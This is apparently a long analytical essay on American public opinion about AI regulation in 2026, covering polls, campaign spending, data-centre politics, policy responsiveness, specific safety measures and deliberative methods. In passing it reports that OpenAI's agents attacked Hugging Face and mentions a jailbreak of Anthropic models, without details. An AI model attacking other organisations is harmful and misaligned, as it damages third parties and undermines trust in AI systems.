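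Other pollsters found slightly more concern when they let people choose more than one issue or pick from a list. Echelon Insights (2026) had voters choose the two biggest issues from a list of sixteen, and The Argument, the magazine whose extinction poll appeared earlier, asked people for their top two. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) instead asked registered voters, without giving a list, which one issue they most wanted local candidates for Congress to talk about.

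| Poll (2026) | What people did | AI | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July | Named the most important problem | Under 0.5% | Government and poor leadership, 28% |
| Pew Research Center, July | Named one issue for candidates to discuss | Under 4% | The economy, 29% |
| Echelon Insights, June | Picked two issues from a list | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| The Argument, mid-2026 | Gave their top two issues | 6% | – |

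People answer very differently when a pollster brings up AI. In a poll described by Harbath in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81% of voters called it essential or important that the 2028 presidential candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. It is easy to call an issue important when you don't have to weigh it against others.

AI became more important to people, but from a very low starting point. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January, though it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Gallup's figures for AI then hardly moved before the summer. Its figures can change quickly in response to events. After the war with Iran began, the share of people naming war in the Middle East rose from less than 0.5% in February to 5% in March and 8% in April. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing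 The Argument's results, worried that only a crisis would cause a similar rise for AI.

Something close to one happened in September, when insiders at AI companies publicly warned of disaster. Even so, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in October. The Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) found that voters in both parties held this view. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that on election day about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and three in ten chose the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

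In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6% expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, and 93% expected inflation to be. Their expectations were about right. A campaigner who shows them another poll with 70% support for regulation is telling them something they may already believe. They would need evidence that AI is among the issues voters care about most.

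### How 65% support can decide almost no votes

In a hypothetical district, 100,000 people vote and 65,000 of them want more AI regulation. Based on Echelon's figure, 4,000 of these voters put AI among their two biggest issues. The remaining numbers are guesses. Of the 4,000, 80% want more regulation and 10% want less. Half of each group can tell which candidate is closer to them on AI, and half of those already planned to vote for that candidate. One in ten of the other half would switch.

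The candidate who favours regulation then gains

4,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 80 votes

and loses 10 by the same calculation. A net 70 people change sides, and since each takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, the margin moves by 140 votes, or 0.14 percentage points. Very few races are that close.

Raising salience would change this result, but raising overall support from 65% to 75% wouldn't unless some of the new supporters also cared a great deal. If AI were a top-two issue for 20% of voters, the margin would move by 0.7 points. If three in ten of the available voters were also willing to switch, instead of one in ten, it would move by 2.1 points, which is enough to decide a close Senate race.

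Voters also need to know which candidate to switch to, which was hard in 2026. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll from mid-September in which 42% trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a gap within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant advantage for Democrats. Different wording or samples could explain the conflicting results, but the parties' positions were also unclear. Rothschild describes Democrats as lacking a unified plan and Republicans as divided between the president's enthusiasm for rapid development and more cautious views.

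The example leaves out people who donate, volunteer or decide not to vote because of AI. It also assumes that politicians worry only about votes already at stake. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators also consider opinions voters might form later, if an opponent or a journalist drew attention to a vote. A senator deciding whether to block safety tests this year may think about the advertisement an opponent could run after an AI-assisted attack next year. On this view, a large majority with little interest in AI can still restrain politicians, particularly from actions that would look terrible in hindsight.

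### Campaign money

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the midterms through *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, drew much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, and opposed candidates who wanted stricter AI rules. Its main rival, Public First, supported regulation.

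Sledge analysed the two networks' spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to a summary of his figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

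Other politicians could easily read the result as a warning that if they write an AI bill, opponents will spend millions of dollars against them. The result is weaker evidence about what voters wanted, because Lasher and Bores were both Democrats in a crowded field and the $21.3 million includes money spent on Bores's behalf. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future spent much more cautiously after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still held $34 million. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge attributes the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. If he is right, the super PACs, which have strong reason to study how voters feel about AI, had concluded that their support could hurt a candidate. The unspent money may still have had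 an effect, because a legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill knows it is available for the next election.

Then most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost, including their largest general election bet, a candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First had spent money to bring about such a result, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans in general. A fair test would compare the Republicans AI groups supported with similar Republicans they didn't. If both did equally badly, the AI money made no visible difference.

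The most widely quoted total is easy to misuse because most of the money had nothing to do with AI. White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, with $74.7 million on the losing side. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), a later and fuller count, attributed about $170 million of the $250 million to the cryptocurrency industry, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. Crypto groups spent $64 million against a single candidate, Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race.

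White's work offers a good way to check a super PAC's claimed success rate, which is to count the competitive races separately. Fairshake, the largest crypto network, advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The records of AI groups on either side should be checked the same way.

### Data centres and the November vote

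Data centres made AI an issue in the 2026 midterm campaign, which warnings about its long-term dangers had not done. The public was evenly split on data centres in a September 2025 poll, with 44% in support, but has since shifted to outright opposition, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Critics of data centres did well in several state elections in November 2025, but no exit polls could show whether the issue had changed votes (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026, Levy (2026) was reporting in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* that local opposition had changed the elections and drawn the president into defending the industry.

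CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters in the 2026 exit polls said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote. Large majorities opposed having one in their community, nationally and in every contested Senate state. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats.

The same exit polls suggest that AI did not win the midterms for the Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Democrats were more hostile to data centres to begin with, so opponents would have leaned Democratic even if the issue hadn't changed a single vote. "A major factor" is also another prompted answer, and a voter can call several issues major factors but decide on only one of them.

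The result also has simpler explanations. In July, 42% of voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Donald Trump and 22% as a vote for him, according to Pew Research Center (2026). CBS News (2026) concluded from exit polls that the economic issues that had helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party in 2026. To isolate the effect of data centres, a pollster could interview the same people before and after the campaign and check whether opponents of data centres were more likely to switch parties than other people with the same original party, income and view of Trump.

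A ballot measure would be a cleaner test, because voters can decide one question without weighing it against a candidate's views on inflation. But someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills, water, noise or farmland, and a company could meet all of those objections by building it elsewhere. Such a vote gives a legislature good grounds to act on where data centres go and who pays for their power, but it is poor evidence that voters want developers to be required to test frontier models, unless the measure includes that requirement.

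### Why "too little regulation" should fall after a law passes

Public opinion can affect policy through elections, but politicians may also adjust policy between elections because they read polls, expect a backlash or agree with their voters. Political scientists use *responsiveness* to mean how much policy changes when opinion changes.

Christopher Wlezien set out the standard model in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat compares the temperature you want with the temperature of the room and asks for heat only while there is a gap. Wlezien proposed that the public treats policy in the same way:

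*R* = *P*\* − *P*.

Here *P*\* is the amount of policy people want, *P* is the amount they have, and *R* is their *relative preference*, or how much more or less they want. Wlezien studied whether Americans said the government spent too much, too little or about the right amount. When defence spending rose, fewer people wanted it to rise further.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's question about AI regulation has the same three answers, so it also measures *R*, not *P*\*. An invented example shows why this matters. In it, the strictness of AI regulation runs from 0 to 100, and 8% of people want a level of 10, 22% want 20, 25% want 35, 25% want 50 and 20% want 70. The average of these preferred levels is about 40, and the current law is at 20.

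| Actual level of regulation | "Too little" | "About right" | "Too much" | Average *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, before any new law | 70% | 22% | 8% | about +20 |
| 35, after a moderate law | 45% | 25% | 30% | about +5 |
| 50, after a strict law | 20% | 25% | 55% | about −10 |

Nobody in this example changes their mind about how much regulation they want, yet a moderate law cuts the share saying "too little" from 70% to 45% and almost quadruples the share saying "too much". Opponents could present those figures as proof that voters regretted the law, even though it gave many of them what they asked for. Supporters can prepare for this by also asking, in advance, whether people would keep or repeal the specific rules.

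The strict law in the example goes too far for most people, even though 70% had wanted more regulation.

The model works only if people notice what the government does. Someone who never hears that a state has made AI developers publish safety plans would go on saying "too little" after the law had passed. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), a study of the United States, Britain and Canada, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found that the public reacts more clearly to spending in areas it cares about. They also argued that federal systems make it harder for people to tell which government did what. AI is a low-salience issue covered by a patchwork of state laws, so a slow public reaction would be unsurprising.

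The amount of regulation people want can also change as AI does. If AI agents start attacking companies, people may want stricter rules, so *P*\* rises while *P* stays the same. The share of people answering "too little" would then grow even though the government had repealed nothing. A pollster would have to ask about specific rules to tell whether people wanted more regulation or thought they had less.

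### Whose opinion policy follows

The best-known evidence that majorities have little influence is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). It collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in national policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, it estimated support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile, and scored the positions of major interest groups.

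When Gilens and Page put the preferences of all three groups into one statistical model, the coefficient was 0.76 for affluent citizens, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for people with middle incomes. The last figure was indistinguishable from zero. Change was also difficult in general. When about 80% of the public wanted a policy change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

Critics point out that affluent and middle-income people usually wanted the same policies. The two groups' preferences had a correlation of 0.78, which makes it hard for any model to separate their influence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (J. Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle group 47%. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*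 (Peter Enns, 2015) argues that both groups tend to rank policies similarly, so a government that follows one will mostly satisfy the other.

Gilens and Page reply that people don't have influence if they get what they want only because richer people want it too. They also object that counting wins treats a two-point disagreement the same as a forty-point one. These are fair objections, but the critics' evidence makes it hard to argue that ordinary Americans always lose to rich ones. The finding about interest groups has held up better. All three influences together explained less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes, so many other factors matter too.

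For AI regulation, the gap between rich and ordinary citizens is probably less important than the gap between citizens and organised groups. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, better-off people cared less about safety but more about having government write the rules, so they aren't simply opponents of regulation. AI companies, by contrast, have large budgets, technical knowledge that legislators need, and strong views about particular clauses. Polls from 2023 found majorities for strong rules on AI, and Gilens and Page's four-year limit gives Congress until 2027 to act before its response should be counted as a failure.

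The evidence from state governments is slightly more encouraging. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, estimated support for 39 policies in every state. A state was much more likely to have a policy if more of its residents supported it, but policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. Both can be true if, say, states adopt a policy once support reaches 70% instead of 50%. Policy followed opinion more closely on more salient issues.

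Their method is hard to apply to AI because opinion seems to vary too little from state to state. If 65 to 75% of people want more regulation nearly everywhere, differences in support can't explain why California has a law on frontier models and most states don't. States differ far more in the size of their AI industry, which party is in control and whether there is a determined sponsor.

Politicians may also be wrong about what their voters want. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state-level politicians to estimate their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians from both parties, especially Republicans, thought their constituents were much more conservative than they really were. One likely reason is that politicians hear most from the people who contact them, who aren't typical voters.

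AI wasn't among the nine issues. Congressional staff judged its salience well in 2026, but they may not know how many voters want mandatory testing. The people most likely to contact an office about a clause in an AI bill work for AI companies or for groups that campaign on AI safety, and neither group is representative of voters.

### Four decisions compared with the polls

Between September 2024 and June 2026, governments made four prominent decisions about AI regulation for which there are polls from around the same time. Two went the way most people wanted.

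| Decision | Poll from around that time | With the majority? | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's governor vetoes SB 1047, 29 September 2024 | 62% for the bill, 25% against (September 2024) | No | Opposition from AI companies |
| Senate votes 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, 1 July 2025 | More than 70% wanted both state and federal regulators involved (May 2025) | Yes | State officials defending their powers |
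| California's governor signs SB 53, 29 September 2025 | 80% of Americans would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly (2025) | Yes | The bill asked less of companies |
| Executive order leaves federal reviews of AI models voluntary, June 2026 | 65% for required reviews, 22% for voluntary ones (June 2026) | No | The president's strategy for the industry |

Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and most polls found more support than opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Newsom said the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, which could give the public a false sense of security. This is a serious argument, and he may have believed it.

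The veto is good evidence that majority support in polls wasn't enough to make the bill law. It doesn't prove that opinion had no effect, because polls on the bill conflicted and Newsom could doubt that voters wanted it. There had also been no major AI disaster to make a veto politically dangerous. To see whether opinion affected the legislature, a researcher could estimate support in each district and compare members of the same party. If opinion mattered, Democrats from districts with stronger support should have voted for the bill more often than other Democrats.

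In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) treats the vote as near-unanimous agreement between Congress and the voters, and contrasts it with Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

The essay's description of Congress as "essentially unanimous" is too strong, since the House had voted for the bill with the moratorium in it. Opposition in the Senate was also weaker than the 99 votes suggest. A compromise had collapsed the day before, and once the provision was certain to fail, senators who had wanted it had no reason to vote to keep it. Ted Cruz, its leading advocate, voted to remove it.

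Public opinion can't have changed much in six weeks, but attention to the moratorium grew. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted against it if she had. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected to losing their powers, and children's advocates and the music industry objected to losing particular state laws. These events fit Lax and Phillips's finding that opinion has more influence when an issue is visible. They fit equally well with the explanation that state officials' opposition defeated the moratorium and the polls were just a useful argument for them.

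If voters caused the senators to change position, calls and letters should have surged beforehand, and senators from the states where the moratorium was least popular should have moved first. If state officials caused the change, senators should have moved after hearing from their own governor or attorney general, regardless of polling in their state. Senators' offices keep records of both kinds of contact. The December order suggests that both kinds of influence are limited, because the president pursued much the same aim without needing a vote.

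**The signing of SB 53.** A year to the day after vetoing one bill on catastrophic risk, Newsom signed another by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. This is the most informative of the four cases because so much stayed the same. The governor, the sponsor and the legislature's majority party were the same both times, so they can't explain the different result. Public opinion probably can't either, since polls show no sign of a large shift.

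SB 53 was lighter than the bill Newsom had vetoed, and it followed a report from a group of experts he had asked for advice after the veto. OpenAI and Google had fought the first bill but didn't oppose SB 53, which fits the pattern CSIS found across the states.

Public support may still explain why there was a second bill. A governor who had vetoed a popular measure had some reason to sign the next one he could accept, and Wiener had some reason to think it worth trying again. If so, public opinion helped put AI safety on the agenda, and the companies had great influence over how far the law went. Testing this would require many pairs of bills with similar public support, where only one bill in each pair faces strong industry opposition. If the opposed bills pass about as often as the others, industry matters less than SB 53 suggests.

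President Trump's June 2026 executive order let AI companies choose whether to submit their models for federal review. In an AI Policy Institute poll that month, voters preferred required reviews by about three to one. Of the four decisions, this one most clearly went against what most voters said they wanted.

Party strategy explains it fairly well. Rothschild describes Trump's approach to AI as "all-gas, no-brakes", and AI companies preferred voluntary review. The policy also did him little political damage among his own supporters. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 19% approved of his handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved. Among Republicans, 73% put safety ahead of innovation, yet 40% approved of his handling, 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. Many of his voters disagreed with the policy but didn't hold it against him, as happens when an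 issue has low salience.

Incidents can't explain the order, because OpenAI's agents didn't attack Hugging Face until the following month. The attack does partly test what an incident can do. It alarmed Congress and the public, but in September the White House again agreed on voluntary measures with the companies. If the administration later makes reviews compulsory soon after Republican approval of Trump's AI policy falls, that would suggest opinion led to the change. Another attack would be the more likely cause if the change came soon after it while Republican opinion held steady.

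### How to find out whether opinion was the cause

Four decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and studying each more closely has limits, but an experiment can provide better evidence. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters across New Mexico about a spending proposal shortly before the state legislature considered it. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinion than the legislators who received no results. Because the selection was random, the difference can be attributed to the information.

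A group that wants an AI law could repeat Butler and Nickerson's experiment before a state vote on mandatory safety tests, though the results may be disappointing. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look up opinion in their districts. Only 11% did, and those who looked were no better at estimating it afterwards. Campaigners can learn from a difference between the two studies, which is that Butler and Nickerson supplied one number about one bill just before the vote, while Kalla and Porter offered a website covering many issues.

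One legislature would also be too small, so several states would have to take part. With 80 members split into two groups of 40, and about half expected to vote for the bill anyway, the experiment would reliably detect only an effect of at least about 30 percentage points. The letters should report salience as well as support, because a member who learns that 70% of the district wants safety tests will want to know how many of those supporters would change their vote over the issue.

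## Turning support into design choices

California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers of frontier models fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives in immediate danger. Voters can reasonably judge whether the state should hear sooner when people might die. But a poll could not have shown whether the standard deadline should be fifteen days or ten, because that depends on how long an investigation takes and what officials would do with an early report, and most voters have never thought about either.

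Public opinion can guide a legislator on a law's purpose, which harms to prioritize, what burdens people would accept in return for protection, and which institutions they would trust with the power. It can't determine how much computation makes a model dangerous, or whether a test of a model's knowledge of bioweapons works. Many clauses involve both kinds of question. A computing threshold is partly an engineer's estimate of which models could do serious damage, and partly a decision about how many harmless models to regulate to avoid missing a harmful one.

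### Measures for the most powerful models

In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about specific rules for advanced AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported requiring companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. The same share supported independent outside review before deployment, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky system. Party made little difference, with 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans supporting the blocking power, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

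Support was weaker for blocking, the toughest measure. Among respondents, 55% "strongly" supported disclosure, 53% independent review and 45% blocking, and opposition rose from 11% to about 20%. The answers on disclosure include no "not sure" category. When Verasight offered one in a question about who should have the final say in a safety dispute, 35% chose it.

Another result from the same survey is a reason to treat the 89% with caution. Verasight also asked about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. When the question didn't name him, 69% of respondents supported it, as did 59% of Republicans. If most people support taking half of an industry's shares, many of them may support almost anything that restrains AI companies, without having compared different measures.

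In the same month, the National Cyber Director cited national security in telling the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations (Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*). A disclosure law could require companies to publish every result, or to give the details to a regulator and a summary to everyone else. Both versions fit the poll, but the second would keep instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards out of public view.

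### Measures for everyday uses

When AI helps decide who gets a loan or a hospital appointment, people mainly want a person to remain involved. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University surveyed 2,122 American adults in April and May 2026. More than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a human in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). People across political parties wanted this right, as did those with the most positive views of AI.

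Other surveys help explain what kind of human involvement people mean. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. That result supports a duty to supervise, which is much milder than a ban. In March the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked how people would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than humans. 81% wanted both AI and a human, 14% wanted a human alone and 3% wanted AI alone. Some of the 81% may have thought that two readers would catch more problems than one. Others presumably wanted somebody to answer for the result, even with some extra cost or delay.

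The best evidence that this support persists after people hear counter-arguments comes from a summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. The researchers gave respondents a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, and had experts from both sides check the text. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 79% then favoured government tests for new AI programs that make important decisions about people, 78% favoured audits of programs already in use, and 74% wanted companies to tell the government how they had trained the AI. The university reported that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation but still favoured the proposals.

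The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) found almost the same support for tests (78%) and slightly less for audits (74%) in a 2026 round with 2,509 adults. The researchers chose policies that already had support from both parties, so the agreement they found can't show how often Republicans and Democrats agree in general. Both rounds also used opt-in panels.

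### Whom people trust to regulate

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and most doubt that their government can do it well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found in February 2026 that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In Annenberg's survey, which began the same week, 65% said the government had done too little. If both figures describe the same population, at least 32% of adults hold both views.

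People can distrust the government and still want it to act on AI, just as someone who thinks the local police are incompetent may still want burglars caught, and is likely to ask for better police. The distrust also depends partly on who holds office. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. AI companies are not a popular alternative, since 59% lacked confidence in them to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024.

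Pollsters get different answers when they ask who should be in charge.

- Fox News (December 2025) offered voters several bodies, and 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center (spring 2026) asked only whether the federal government or the states should lead, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% the states and 33% weren't sure.
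- Verasight (June 2026) asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 49% chose the government and 16% the companies.

The industry came first in the Fox News poll, with just over a quarter of voters, because the question split government into three options, which together had 61%. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people slightly prefer public authority to private. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge one model's safety. 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about it. People are more willing to give the government authority in principle than to trust its judgement in a particular case.

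Specialised and independent bodies poll much better. The Program for Public Consultation found 80% support for a new federal agency to oversee AI. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harris survey for Harvard in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72% said independent experts should test AI products (Public Citizen). These questions describe an institution that doesn't exist yet, so its support hasn't been reduced by any record of failure. Still, the pattern suggests that legislators can reasonably respond to distrust by leaving less to the discretion of whoever is in office. A statute can do this by fixing the grounds for a decision, requiring published reasons, bringing in outside reviewers and dividing appointments between the parties.

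### From findings to choices

| Poll finding | Design choice it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 89% want companies to publish safety-test results (Verasight) | A legal duty to disclose, instead of a voluntary promise | Which tests, what a company may withhold for security, and how soon it must publish |
| 89% want independent review before deployment (Verasight) | A reviewer the developer doesn't control | Who accredits and pays reviewers, what methods they use, and what counts as a pass |
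| 80% would let the federal government block a risky system (Verasight) | A public body, and not only the company, can stop a release | The trigger, decision-maker, standard of proof, appeal and duration |
| 65% choose required over voluntary review (AI Policy Institute) | Binding duties for advanced AI | Which models count as advanced, by computation, revenue or some other measure |
| Over 73% want a legal right to deal with a human (Johns Hopkins) | Human contact in medicine, courts, schools and benefits | Whether the human can overrule the AI, and how long people may have to wait |
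| 78% want tests for AI that makes important decisions (Program for Public Consultation) | Testing before use in hiring, lending and insurance | How to measure bias, and how much error is too much |
| 80% want a new federal agency (Program for Public Consultation) | A specialised regulator | Its budget, its members, and its relation to existing regulators |
| 52% want the federal government to lead, 15% the states (Annenberg) | A substantial federal role | Whether states may be stricter |

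The middle column still requires judgement. Majority support for independent review is a good reason for a legislator to include it, but doesn't justify including a version that won't work.

Polls are least useful for setting numerical thresholds. The draft Great American AI Act would have put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, Haug Partners reports. If a pollster asked whether $500 million is about right, people's answers would mostly depend on the other numbers in the question. A more useful question is whether a start-up with a dangerous model should have the same duties as a large company. If most people say yes, a revenue threshold is probably the wrong tool, and experts can look for a better one.

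### What 80% support for a blocking power leaves undecided

Verasight asked about giving the federal government authority to block an AI system's release "if it is found to pose a risk". Every useful AI system poses some risk, so the wording doesn't specify what kind and degree of danger would justify a block. It also leaves out who would decide, how strong the evidence must be, whether the company could appeal, and how long a block could last.

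All of these were in dispute the week of the survey. About a week earlier, the Department of Commerce had put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused senior officials' request to withdraw them voluntarily. Amodei argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak", a limited way round the models' safeguards, didn't justify withdrawing them from everyone. After the controls came in, Anthropic cut off public access worldwide because it couldn't screen out foreign users in real time, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A legal technology firm sued the government over the restrictions.

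Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". So the company and the officials who overruled it could both have answered "support" to Verasight's question. The controls also had effects beyond Anthropic. According to the Center for American Progress, two weeks after they took effect, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

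Here are three invented laws, each of which would give the federal government the power that 80% supported.

| | Emergency order | Licence | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs that a model could help someone cause mass death | The developer hasn't passed the required safety tests | Evidence that a system would seriously harm people, including by discrimination |
| Decision-maker | The Secretary of Commerce | A new agency | A federal judge, at an agency's request |
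| Standard of proof | Reasonable suspicion | The developer must show that the model is safe | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Appeal | A court hears the developer within ten days | A review board, then the courts | The ordinary appeal courts |
| Duration | 30 days, renewable once | Until the model passes | Until the developer fixes the fault |

Under the emergency order, officials could have acted against Mythos and Fable as fast as they did, but Anthropic would have had a hearing within ten days. Under the licence, the dispute would have taken place before anyone had used the models. Under the court order, the public would have kept access while a judge considered whether a narrow jailbreak was serious enough. A voter could easily support one of these laws and detest another. They also cover different harms, since only the court order applies to a hiring tool that discriminates.

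The standard of proof looks like a matter for lawyers, but it depends on a value judgement that the public can make. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm of releasing a dangerous model, and *C* the cost of blocking a safe one. Blocking does less expected damage than releasing if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

If people think releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, the government should block a model whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 10%. If they think the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The "clear and convincing evidence" standard, which lawyers often put at around 75%, makes sense only for someone who thinks blocking a safe model is three times as bad as releasing a dangerous one.

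A 30-day block does much less harm than a permanent one, so *C* is smaller and weaker evidence can justify it. That is why the emergency order pairs a low standard with a short limit. Experts can estimate *p*, but they have no special authority on how bad one mistake is compared with the other. A pollster could ask the public about that directly.

### How deliberation works

An ordinary poll can't easily fill gaps like these, because people need time and information to form a view on them. Some voters seem to want a part in the decision. In September 2026 a poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores found that voters of both parties agreed the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI (Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*). The wording probably encouraged that answer, and the same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. But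 the result raises the question of how the public could decide anything so detailed.

*Citizens' assemblies* and *deliberative polls* are two attempts at an answer. Both bring together a small group that resembles the population and give it time to learn about a subject. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which organisers invite people at random and then hold a lottery among those who accept. They can weight the lottery so that the group matches the population by age, sex and education. But those who accept probably care more about the subject than those who don't, as in a poll that few people answer.

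Participants then read a briefing, ideally one checked by people on several sides, and discuss it in small groups with a moderator. They also question experts who disagree with each other. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) studied what changes opinions during such discussions. Groups tended to shift towards positions that participants had spoken up for, especially if they had justified them well, but the novelty of an argument made no such difference. This mildly eases the worry that participants just follow whoever talks most.

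A citizens' assembly usually ends with written recommendations and a vote. A deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed, ends with the same questionnaire that participants answered at the start. A control group answers it both times too, without deliberating. The effect of deliberation is then

(participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before).

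Suppose support for licensing AI models falls from 60% to 50% among participants, while news of an AI accident raises it from 60% to 63% in the control group. Deliberation has then lowered support by 13 points rather than 10, because the participants' support would otherwise have risen to 63% too.

Changes can be much larger than that. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a long weekend. Democrats' support for one proposal, a government-funded bond for every newborn child, fell from 62% to 21% after they considered what it would cost, Colorado Politics (2026) reports. Support for AI rules held up when the Program for Public Consultation showed people counter-arguments, but its respondents read them alone at a screen, so we can't be sure that the 80% support for a blocking power would hold after a weekend of discussion.

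### Deliberation about AI

A useful example for legislators comes from Britain in 2019, before chatbots were widespread. Two citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days on a problem AI designers often face: the most accurate system may be the hardest to explain. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports that jurors put accuracy first in two healthcare examples, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, drew on the juries for its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, which tells organisations to take context into account.

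That result is more useful than a finding that most people want explanations, because it suggests that a law should require more explanation from an employer than from a hospital. It also includes the jurors' reasons, which were that medical mistakes can kill people and that a rejected job applicant can learn from an explanation. But 36 jurors are too few to show how many people in Britain would agree.

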